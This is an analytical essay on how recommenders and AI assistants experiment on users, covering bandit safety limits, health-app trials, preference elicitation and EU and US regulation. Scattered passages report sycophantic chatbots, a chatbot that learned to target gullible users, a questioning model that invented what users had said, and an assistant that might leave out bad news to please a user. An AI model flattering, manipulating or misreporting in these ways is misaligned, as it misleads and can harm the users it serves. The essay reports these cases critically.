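After each round, the algorithm must also observe the quantity it is meant to limit. A sensor can record a battery's temperature, but a thumbs-down doesn't measure a user's despair. Even if only 0.02% of conversations exceed the limit, that is 200 cases a day in a system with a million daily conversations. That might be acceptable if exceeding the limit means annoyance, but not if it means serious injury.

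### Audits that swap recommendations

A limit relative to the baseline can't reveal that the baseline itself serves some people badly. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, check this by asking whether any user would be better off with the recommendations the system makes for someone else. They call a system envy-free if, for every pair of users A and B,

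value to A of B's recommendations ≤ value to A of A's own + ε,

where ε is a small margin.

The auditor can't answer this question from existing records, because A has never seen most of B's recommendations. So on some visits, the auditor shows A what the system would have shown B in the same situation and records how A responds. The audit of A ends when the auditor is confident either that someone else's recommendations suit A better or that no one else's are better by more than ε. A conservative budget limits A's losses during the audit. If the system has been serving A badly, the audit may even improve A's experience.

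Comparing every user with every other user would take too long on a large platform. In their simulations with music and film data, Do and colleagues checked 41 randomly chosen users against 75 others each, and those numbers would be the same for a platform of any size. The trade-off is that the certificate allows up to 10% of users to be envious. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 41 has a 44% chance of including none of them.

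Passing the audit also doesn't mean the recommendations are good. When the simulated recommender was too crude to tell users apart, it gave everyone the same recommendations, so no user had reason to envy another's.

A company could audit an assistant's style settings this way, for example by letting user A, who normally gets long replies, try the settings of user B, who gets short ones. It would have to leave out what the assistant remembers about B. Otherwise a reply might reveal B's divorce to A, or suggest a peanut sauce to A, who is allergic, because B is not. Do and colleagues leave it to the auditor to resolve such privacy problems, and the ethics of the experiment, beforehand.

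The result also depends on the reward signal. If the auditor measures value in thumbs-ups, users with honest assistants may appear to envy users with flattering ones. And the method assumes that preferences don't change during the audit. This is more plausible for music than for tone, since someone may want a different tone on a bad day.

### Bandits in health apps

Health apps that learn when to send a message are the closest precedent for an assistant that runs trials on individuals. Researchers have tested several of them in clinical trials.

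| App | Purpose | Decisions per day | Days per person | Algorithm updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2 | More walking | 5 | 90 | Nightly |
| Oralytics | Better toothbrushing | 2 | 70 | Weekly |
| MiWaves | Less cannabis use | 2 | 30 | Daily |

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an app for people with high blood pressure. At each decision point, a form of Thompson sampling determines whether the app suggests some activity, and the reward depends on the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. If sensors indicate the person may be driving, the app sends nothing.

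Liao and colleagues had data from an earlier trial in which 37 healthy adults received suggestions at random times for 42 days. They used these data to set the algorithm's starting estimates and to build a simulator for testing the algorithm before anyone used it.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that HeartSteps can't explore freely because too many messages burden people, who then stop noticing them or abandon the app. Gazi and colleagues also report that the team has redesigned the system between trials, removing suggestions that didn't work and changing the outcome it tries to improve. The algorithm explores for a few months at a time within a design that people then review.

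The messages in Oralytics carried less risk because people had written them in advance and the algorithm explored only when to send them. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 dental patients received electric toothbrushes with sensors. The algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before each morning and evening brushing, and the system drew the prompt at random from the prewritten set.

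Even this narrow question was hard to answer. Each person provided only 140 decisions, so the algorithm pooled everyone's data. The pooled data gave good evidence that evening prompts helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In another situation, the algorithm seemed to learn that prompts worked, but a check against simulated trials suggested that this was chance. An assistant that chooses among several tones and lengths has more options to compare, and it usually gets a vaguer signal than a toothbrush sensor. It may need hundreds of trials on one person to learn something reliable, unless it also uses other people's data.

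The health teams also planned for failures in the algorithm. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems in Oralytics and MiWaves by severity. Red problems, such as the algorithm sending someone far too many prompts, threaten participants or the usefulness of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. Staff only have to document green problems.

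For yellow problems, the researchers wrote fallback rules before the trials began:

- Each morning Oralytics prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, and the phone used its latest copy if a new one didn't arrive.
- If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule, the system gave each prompt a 50% chance.
- If data arrived damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

Oralytics needed all three. Its algorithm crashed in November 2023 and again in January 2024, and each time more than 20 participants kept getting prompts from the schedules on their phones.

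Neither trial sent anyone an unreasonable number of prompts. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Oralytics staff checked each person's prompt count daily. But on the first day of MiWaves, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, which then gave some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed the fault within a day, and it probably did little harm because the algorithm could only send a prompt or not send one. In an assistant with memory, a similar mix-up could show one user another's private history.

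These trials are encouraging, but they had advantages that an assistant lacks. Participants had enrolled in a study, and in Oralytics an ethics board had approved the protocol. Monitoring could focus on software faults and message counts because no single message was likely to hurt anyone.

### Vetted options and open-ended replies

Oralytics' prompts came from a vetted pool, as did the titles in the streaming platform's random row. FABLE, the layer that personalizes an assistant, also filters its options, but Jin and colleagues assume that the surrounding system supplies a correct list of permitted actions. Their algorithm does not check the list, so any errors in it weaken the protection.

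A film or a pre-written prompt is the same every time, so a person can check it once. An assistant's option is an instruction such as "answer briefly", which the model uses to write a new reply each time, so checking the instruction doesn't ensure that every reply is safe. A brief answer about cooking pasta is harmless, but one about mixing painkillers and alcohol might leave out the warning.

The list therefore has to pair each instruction with the topics where the assistant may try it. A company could vary length, tone or the number of clarifying questions when people ask about recipes or spreadsheets. It could use the baseline style whenever someone asks about self-harm, their health or their debts, and it should never vary medical advice to find out what a user likes.

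A topic filter will make mistakes. Suppose 5% of a million daily conversations are in trials, 1% of those concern a sensitive subject, and the filter catches 95% of the sensitive ones. Then 25 people a day would discuss a sensitive subject with an assistant in an experimental style. Few of them are likely to suffer if the only change is a slightly shorter reply, so trials should permit only changes mild enough to do little harm when the filter misses a conversation.

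The subject can also change during a conversation. Someone who asks for a low-calorie dinner may mention three messages later that they have anorexia. The company would have to run the filter on every message and end the trial as soon as the conversation becomes sensitive. It could also check each reply before sending it, since the text can't be judged until it is written.

Filtering also limits what an assistant can learn. If it never varies its tone in conversations about illness, it can't learn from trials how a particular user would like to discuss a diagnosis.

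### Caps on trials and rules for stopping them

A cap limits how many trials any one person receives. With a cap of one trial reply per person per week, the thirteen unwelcome replies that UCB1 could send in the example of styles A and B would go to thirteen different people. If the assistant is learning about a single user, though, the same cap would spread all thirteen over three months.

HeartSteps uses a softer cap. It keeps a running score of recent messages, which Liao and colleagues call the dosage. At each decision point, the app multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point. A message's contribution halves in about 14 decision points, or just under three days. The algorithm weighs the likely benefit of another suggestion against the estimated later burden at the current dosage.

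An assistant could keep such a score for trial replies and experiment less on someone who has just received several. Neither kind of cap limits how bad a single reply can be.

A stopping rule ends a trial when early results suggest harm. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) show in *Should I Stop or Should I Go* that standard rules can easily miss harm to a minority. They simulated an experiment in which half of 2,000 participants received a treatment, and they checked for harm at the halfway point. If the treatment harmed only 10% of people, a common rule stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation.

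This is because the rule tests the average harm, and a harm of 1 to one person in ten raises that average by only 0.1. With 500 people in each group at the halfway check, that is about 1.6 standard errors, and the rule requires 2.37. Among the 100 susceptible participants, the same harm is about 5 standard errors, so a test on them alone would almost certainly stop the experiment. But if only 2% of people are susceptible, the expected result is about 2.2 standard errors even when testing exactly the right 20 people, and the test would miss the harm slightly more than half the time.

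Adam and colleagues propose CLASH, a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which group is susceptible to harm. It uses each participant's recorded characteristics, but not their own result, to estimate their chance of being susceptible. The stopping test then gives more weight to people who seem likely to be susceptible. Adam and colleagues add that it may be best to stop the trial only for the group it harms.

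CLASH needs characteristics that predict who will be harmed. For an assistant, the most useful ones might be signs of depression or an eating disorder, so CLASH raises the same privacy problem as other ways of finding vulnerable users. It also needs a measure of harm, which OpenAI lacked when it tested the version called HH.

Some harms are bad enough to act on without waiting for statistical evidence. If even one trial reply encourages self-harm, the company should pause the trial while someone reads the conversation.

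### What a return to the baseline leaves behind

Fallback rules work in the health apps because the fallback is harmless. When MiWaves couldn't update its algorithm, it kept using the last working version, and when the algorithm couldn't produce a decision, it sent prompts at random. OpenAI's fallback was less reliable because the version it restored was also sycophantic.

Returning to even a good baseline may not undo the effects of a trial. Conservative bandits assume that a trial affects only the round it happens in. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drops this assumption and points out that returning to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget immediately, presumably because the baseline has to start from the state the trials left.

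When an assistant has memory, the effects of a trial can outlast the trial. Suppose a trial gives the assistant a more intimate tone, and a user responds by confiding that their marriage is unhappy, which the assistant stores. When the trial ends, the tone goes back to normal, but the stored fact still affects replies. The assistant might bring up the marriage when the user asks about holidays, for example. The stored fact also spoils later comparisons, because the replies that the company counts as baseline now depend on something the trial produced.

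The company could label everything the assistant stores during a trial and offer to delete it afterwards, but the user would still remember the conversations. Restoring an older model would not by itself undo the reluctance to reconcile that Cheng and colleagues found among users of a sycophantic chatbot.

### Harm that never reaches the data

Every limit described here depends on a measurement, and some harm arrives after the measurement or removes the person from it.

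A user who takes bad advice about resigning may be delighted that day and regret it a month later. Until then, the trial conversation counts as a success and adds to the budget for more trials. At 50,000 trials a day, the company would run 1.5 million in that month.

HeartSteps accounts for delayed effects by adding an estimate of future benefit to the 30-minute step count. The researchers derived that estimate from their earlier trial, so its accuracy depends on how well the trial's 37 healthy adults represent people with high blood pressure. An assistant would need a comparable study that links something observable during a conversation to how people are doing weeks later.

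A different error arises when users leave. Suppose 1,000 users get a new tone and another 1,000 keep the baseline, which has an average reward of 0.5. Of those who get the new tone, 800 like it and give it 0.6, while 200 hate it and never return. From then on, the company sees only the 800, so the new tone appears to beat the baseline by 0.6 to 0.5. Counting the 200 who left as rewards of 0 would lower its average to 0.48, below the baseline. A conservative budget has the same weakness if it counts only conversations that take place. When someone leaves after one terrible reply, the company deducts 0.45 from the budget once, however much that person loses by going without the assistant afterwards.

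Missing data are less of a problem when the cause of the loss is unrelated to the trial. An engineering fault made the data of 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants unusable, but the fault was probably unrelated to how they responded to prompts, so the other 72 can still fairly represent the whole group.

Keeping everyone in the calculation is a simple and worthwhile rule, but someone who found the tone silly and someone the assistant pushed into a crisis can both get a score of 0. The score also doesn't reveal when people become dependent on the assistant, since they use it more and score well. The company could ask a sample of those who left why they did, although the people harmed most may be the least likely to answer.

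## Whether asking users can replace testing on them

When an assistant tests a reply on a user, it learns from the test only after the user has received the reply, but it can ask a question beforehand. For example, an assistant that doesn't know whether a student wants blunt or gentle feedback on an essay can ask before it writes any, and the student then knows what it is trying to find out. Most feeds learn mainly from what people do, because few people open a video app to answer questions, but an assistant is already in a conversation. Asking people what they want, known as preference elicitation, therefore looks like a way to get the benefits of exploration without experimenting on anyone.

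### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the wrong feedback style makes a reply worth 0.4 less to the student, and answering a question costs the student 0.05 in time and patience. If p is the chance that the assistant guesses wrong, it should ask when

0.4 × p > 0.05,

which means whenever it is less than 87.5% sure. An assistant split 50/50 expects to lose 0.2 by guessing, so it should ask. One that is 90% sure expects to lose only 0.04, so it should go ahead.

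A 50/50 guess also tests the student's preference, because the student's reaction shows which style to use next time. But guessing loses 0.2 on average, four times as much as asking. For a simple preference that the student can state, asking is clearly better.

The result changes if people answer unreliably. Suppose students name the style that suits them only 80% of the time. When both styles are equally likely, asking and following the answer has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.13, which is still lower than the 0.2 from guessing. But if the assistant is already 75% sure, guessing has an expected loss of 0.10, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

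Asking is more attractive when a preference lasts. An assistant that is 90% sure of the preference and never checks has an expected loss of 0.4 over ten essays, so a single question with a reliable answer is a small burden by comparison.

### Five questions for a new user

An assistant could ask about dozens of things, but most of them don't matter to any given user. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use correlations between preferences. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too, so one answer is evidence about several preferences.

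Their method, CAPE, learns these correlations in advance from other users' complete preference profiles. It asks a new user the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about them, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, and repeats. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model writes a reply to match. In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone, then asks the one who says yes about humour and the one who says no about formal definitions.

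Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users with medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. In the table, 0 is the score of a reply written with no information about the user's preferences, and 100 is the score of one written with complete information.

| Approach | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
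| Same model trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| No questions, assumes average preferences | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Assuming a user has average preferences gives a score of about 75.5 across the four subjects. CAPE's five questions raise it to 80.8, or about one point per question. Most of the benefit comes from knowing what people generally like, which requires data about other users but no questions to the current user.

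Asking users poor questions can produce worse replies than asking none. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences made the reply fit the user worse than a generic one. When they made their simulated users more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the users, and the simulated users responded as if they had made them.

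The student example gives a rough idea of whether five questions are worth asking. If going from 0 to 100 on this scale is worth 0.4 per reply, CAPE's gain of 5.3 points is worth about 0.02 per reply. Asking five questions loses 0.25, so the gain makes up for that loss only after about twelve replies. The answers may not stay useful that long, since the same person may want rigour in maths and intuition in biology.

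### Mixing questions with trials

People also volunteer what they want, for example by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) adds such statements to a bandit algorithm and proves that stated priorities are not enough on their own.

In their model, each person gives every quality a weight, and a hotel's value is the sum of its scores multiplied by those weights. The order in which people name qualities depends only on the differences between the weights. Someone with weights of 1 for price and 0 for cleanliness mentions price first 73% of the time, and so does someone with weights of 2 and 1. But they prefer different hotels:

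| Hotel | Price score | Cleanliness score | Value with weights 1 and 0 | Value with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

An algorithm that uses only the stated priorities can't distinguish these two people. It will keep recommending the wrong hotel to one of them, so its total loss grows in proportion to time.

The algorithm that Cao and colleagues propose starts from the stated priorities and learns the rest from how people rate the options it tries, adding a UCB-style bonus for options it is uncertain about. In simulations based on hotel and beer reviews, it lost less reward than methods that learned from ratings alone. A more robust version still beat its rivals when the software assigned the wrong priorities to a user in 20% of messages. But once the software gets about half of the messages wrong, no method can reliably recover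 the true priorities from them.

The proof applies to questions about priorities. An assistant that instead asked "X or Y?" would learn which hotel each person prefers. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ID-TAP, a system built around comparisons of this kind. For each user, it has 400 descriptions of how the assistant might behave, based on the user's history. It shows the user two replies, one written under the description it currently ranks highest and one under an alternative, and the user picks the better one.

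ID-TAP chooses the challenger with the lowest value of

(expected loss of quality)² / (expected gain in information).

A challenger that looks 0.1 worse than the favourite and should provide 0.02 units of information scores 0.5. One that looks 0.3 worse would need to provide 0.18 units to get the same score. The system therefore tests a weak candidate only if the comparison should provide a lot of information.

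After ten comparisons per request, ID-TAP's reply beat a plain one 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best rival. ID-TAP's method of choosing challengers contributed little, since picking them at random lowered the quality score by only 0.005 to 0.020 across three datasets, on a scale where 1 was the best result.

Ten comparisons are also a lot to ask of a user. If each imposes a burden of 0.05, the total is 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 lost by using the wrong style once. A comparison is still exploration, but a milder form, because users know they have a choice and can always choose the current favourite.

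### Learning from invented people

An assistant that offers reminders or suggestions unprompted has to learn when people welcome them. Badly timed suggestions annoy people, and asking first can interrupt them just as much. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 1,000 invented people going through a week of daily activities and reacting to an assistant's suggestions. They used about 100,000 of these reactions to train a small model in what people tend to want, such as brief messages or a request for confirmation before the assistant acts.

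The assistant then adapts to its actual user. If the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates some aspect of it below 3 out of 5, the assistant adjusts its behaviour on that aspect. The adjustment fades if later feedback doesn't support it. Because the assistant acts before asking for feedback, this method reduces the number of bad trials but doesn't eliminate them.

Only one of these four teams, Xuan and colleagues, tested its system on real people. They showed 34 people picture stories about everyday situations, each with two possible assistant responses, and the participants chose the personalized one 62% of the time. But the assistant had not learned those participants' preferences, so the result suggests that its behaviour seemed more suitable in general, and provides little evidence about whether it can learn what a particular person wants.

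The same participants then had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that stayed the same, or one that alternated. Average trust and satisfaction were higher with the adaptive assistant than with the fixed one. Each group had only about eleven people, so Xuan and colleagues treat this result as descriptive and not as a test.

The other three studies relied on simulated users or automated judges, and Xuan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of simulator can matter. The assistant made the right decision about whether to interrupt 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 40.4% with Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 had also helped produce the training data, so the assistant may have learned how GPT-4.1 simulates users. Good results with simulated users are a reason to try a method on real users, but they are weak evidence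 that it will work for them.

### When watching is not enough

An assistant might observe what a user chooses instead of asking questions or running trials. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach can fail permanently if the user is biased.

They imagine a user who tries options and learns from the results, and an assistant that sees only the choices. Suppose a student's flashcards work on 40% of days, but the student counts half of the bad days as good ones. The student then perceives a success rate of

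0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

Another student, for whom flashcards really do work on 70% of days, shows exactly the same pattern of choices if both start with the same beliefs. More data doesn't help tell the two apart. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices did no better than chance at distinguishing biased users from unbiased ones.

The people in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model eventually learn what is best for them. Here the user may never find out.

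Confirmation bias is harder to analyse because the distortion depends on what the user believes. The surer a student is that flashcards work, the more readily they explain away a bad day. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 rounds. Nobody yet knows whether observation alone can reveal this kind of bias.

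The assistant can reveal a user's bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types well when the assistant also dictated the choices. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

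Biechy and colleagues call this active preference elicitation, but the assistant runs a trial designed to go badly instead of asking the user a question. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. The method also fails for some biases. A user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user with less effective options would. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, with no human participants.

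So passive learning is sometimes insufficient, but an assistant doesn't necessarily have to run trials. The proof assumes the assistant can't see how the user's choices turn out. If it asked the student whether flashcards work, it would get the biased answer, but it could also ask for the student's last five test scores. Those would help it distinguish the two students without making anything fail.

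### Style preferences and values

Questions work best when people already know the answer. Most people can say whether they like bullet points, but fewer know how they would weigh a better salary against time with their children until they face the choice, and some change their minds when they do. Simulated users don't have this difficulty because researchers give each of them a complete set of preferences. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences, and that CAPE does not help people form preferences they have not yet considered.

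Wording affects the answer too. Someone who says yes to "honest feedback" may say no to "a list of everything wrong with your draft", although an assistant might do the same thing in both cases. Format also matters, since the feed study mentioned earlier succeeded with interviews but not with forms.

A question can also influence the person who answers it. "Should I be stricter with you?" implies that the student's work is poor, so it may itself cause a preference shift. People get tired of answering, so the fifth question probably bothers them more than the first. Someone who clicks through it to reach the reply may give an answer that is less accurate than a good guess.

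The most serious objection is that someone's style preferences, such as the length, tone or humour they like in a reply, don't reveal their values, such as honesty, independence or family. CAPE and ID-TAP mostly learn about style. Xuan and colleagues' assistant learns some things that are closer to values, such as how much it may do without permission.

Users see mistakes about style immediately, so these are easy to correct, but mistakes about values can go unnoticed. If an assistant wrongly assumes that a user puts salary above family time, its career advice may still be well written and persuasive, and the user may discover the mistake only after a year in the wrong job.

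An assistant can also mistake a request about tone for a request to withhold information. Suppose a user asks for gentle comments on a business plan that is bound to lose money. If the assistant leaves out the bad news, it is acting as if the user had said they would rather not know.

Trials would make this mistake more likely. The user may well give the incomplete reply a thumbs-up, as people did with the flattering chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and the assistant would learn to leave out bad news again. Asking at least lets the user say, "Be gentle, but tell me everything." Asking people about their values is imperfect, but it is better than testing what they react to.

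### Whether systems obey

Asking users for feedback helps only if the system acts on it. TikTok lets people mark a video "Not Interested", and Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether this works. They ran automated accounts in the mobile app and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others, so that accounts with the same history could each respond differently to the same topic.

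An account searched for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The topic came to make up 38% to 45% of the feed, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

In an initial test with cooking, copies of the account then went through another 200 videos each:

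| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed without personalization. Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment 15 times, five for each topic. In ten of the runs, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, even though the accounts using the button watched each unwanted video before marking it. The button therefore had to outweigh the watch time.

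Next, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that was still rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 runs where accounts had rejected the topic by skipping, but in only 5 of the 15 where they had used "Not Interested".

TikTok therefore does respond to what users tell it, at least while they keep saying it. If a topic later returns to the feed, whether TikTok has disregarded the user's request depends on what they meant by "Not Interested", which the button doesn't let them specify. If they were describing their current taste, watching the topic again is reasonable evidence that their interest has returned. But someone who is trying to stop gambling may mean it as a lasting limit, and one evening of watching betting videos shouldn't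 cancel that.

The accounts were also more persistent than most people would be, and they followed only one topic. Real users may not find the button, which is in the share menu or appears after a long press. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant reduction may still be smaller than a user expects. Their results therefore don't contradict the young person with disordered eating who felt that telling TikTok she wasn't interested worked against her.

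An assistant can ask the user whether a request is a passing taste or a lasting limit, but it still has to decide what to do when the user's behaviour conflicts with their words. If a user asks for blunt criticism and then gives two blunt replies a thumbs-down, a system that learns from ratings may drift back to praise without telling them. It would be better to ask whether the user still wants bluntness, and to keep following the original request until the user changes it. If the user asked the assistant never to mention betting, though, it should obey without checking, because the question would bring the subject up again.

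## Whether companies can police their own experiments

When a user tells an assistant never to mention betting, only the company that runs it can check whether a later experiment has overridden the request. The company also chooses the guardrail metrics for its experiments and decides when to stop them. Critics doubt that a company can police its own experiments fairly when it profits from the numbers they are meant to raise.

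Companies have better data than any outsider, and they can act faster. Meta's researchers could compare how teenagers felt about their bodies with what Instagram had shown them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest platforms, opened a formal case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to publish a preliminary finding on the app's design.

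But a company can act quickly only on harm it has noticed, and its incentives affect how hard it looks. OpenAI's test of HH included no measure of users' distress. Meta did look for harm, but the public learned about its study of teenagers from Reuters.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their own design creates. In February 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had done neither adequately (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features, and argued that a constant supply of new content puts users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour.

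The Commission also said that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Frequent opening was also a sign of compulsive use in the donated TikTok histories. TikTok has this information about every user, so it could have considered it.

The Commission found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Sleep reminders on another short-video platform increased late-night use, so TikTok would still need to experiment on users, but with the different goal of finding out whether the breaks work.

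TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

Two more findings followed. In July, the Commission objected to how TikTok protected children's accounts from adults, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026). The third finding, announced on 6 November in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them. The Commission says this can harm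 vulnerable adults and minors in particular.

The November finding is about how TikTok uses what it has learned. The February finding is mainly about features that keep people watching, and so about the goal. The Commission didn't object to exploration in either finding, and a feed that tried more unrelated subjects might reduce the problem it described in November.

All three findings are preliminary, and as of mid-November TikTok had yet to respond formally to the latest one. It has called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the case but argues that enforcement is slow because regulators rely on platforms' own risk reports and then have to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards and would require companies to prove that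 they comply. Under such a rule, a platform that ignored night-time use could fail because it had no evidence of compliance.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs have challenged the same design features in lawsuits for damages. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. By her account, she got hooked on the platforms in childhood, and her mental health suffered as a result. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

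ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields companies from liability for what other people post. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

The trial judge refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Their detailed arguments were to follow, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, due to start on 27 July, did not take place. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 15-year-old plaintiff settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his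 claim against Meta without any payment from Meta.

Some critics think the verdict rests on weak science. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick cites the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who says researchers disagree about whether heavy social media use can be an addiction. Some point to loss of control and continued use despite harm, while skeptics reply that the studies rely on self-reports and that other researchers haven't replicated the findings. Nesi thinks "addiction" may describe a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority of users.

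Masnick concludes that blanket bans and sweeping lawsuits are the wrong remedy, partly because they hurt young people whom social media helps. The doubts about the word "addiction" are reasonable, and a verdict about one person is weak evidence about users in general. But harm to a small group still matters, and Kaley may belong to that group. Nesi herself argues that reserving "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

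### What Meta's auditor can see

The largest settlement so far gives an outsider unusual access. In August 2026, Meta settled child-safety claims with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) puts the cost at no less than $12 billion, plus $5 billion if the states get Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

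Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) also lists a default two-hour daily limit that only a parent can change, and a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m.

An independent auditor, approved by Meta and the states, will check whether the company complies. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff and take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

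This is far more access than researchers had when they studied TikTok from donated histories. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta makes the changes it agreed to. If Meta tried a new ranking model on teenagers, the auditor could check that the two-hour limit still applied, but would have no clear duty to find out whether the model made them feel worse. Apparently, the states also have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the data.

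TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. Keller finds the settlement's wording similar to Meta's in places but its product commitments weaker. She objects that such private deals give users, including children, no meaningful chance to challenge them. Other plaintiffs' cases continue, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describes.

### Which rules reach assistants

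The EU's AI Act applies to assistants directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit weaknesses arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can't use the excuse that the algorithm found the weakness on its own.

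The ban covers only a short list of weaknesses, though. One chatbot learned to target gullible people among simulated users. A chatbot that did the same with real users might fall outside the ban, because gullibility is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation.

The AI Act also generally requires companies to get informed consent from people before testing high-risk systems on them in real-world conditions, and those people can withdraw at any time. This is close to what critics of secret trials want. But "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a trial of two answer styles in an ordinary assistant would normally fall outside the rule.

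The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. This applies to an assistant only if the European Commission designates it, or a part of it such as web search, as one of these services. The closest equivalent in an assistant is a switch that turns memory off. Both options limit how a company uses what it has learned about a person, but neither stops exploration. A company can show everyone random film titles, or assign people at random to a new version of a model, without profiling anybody.

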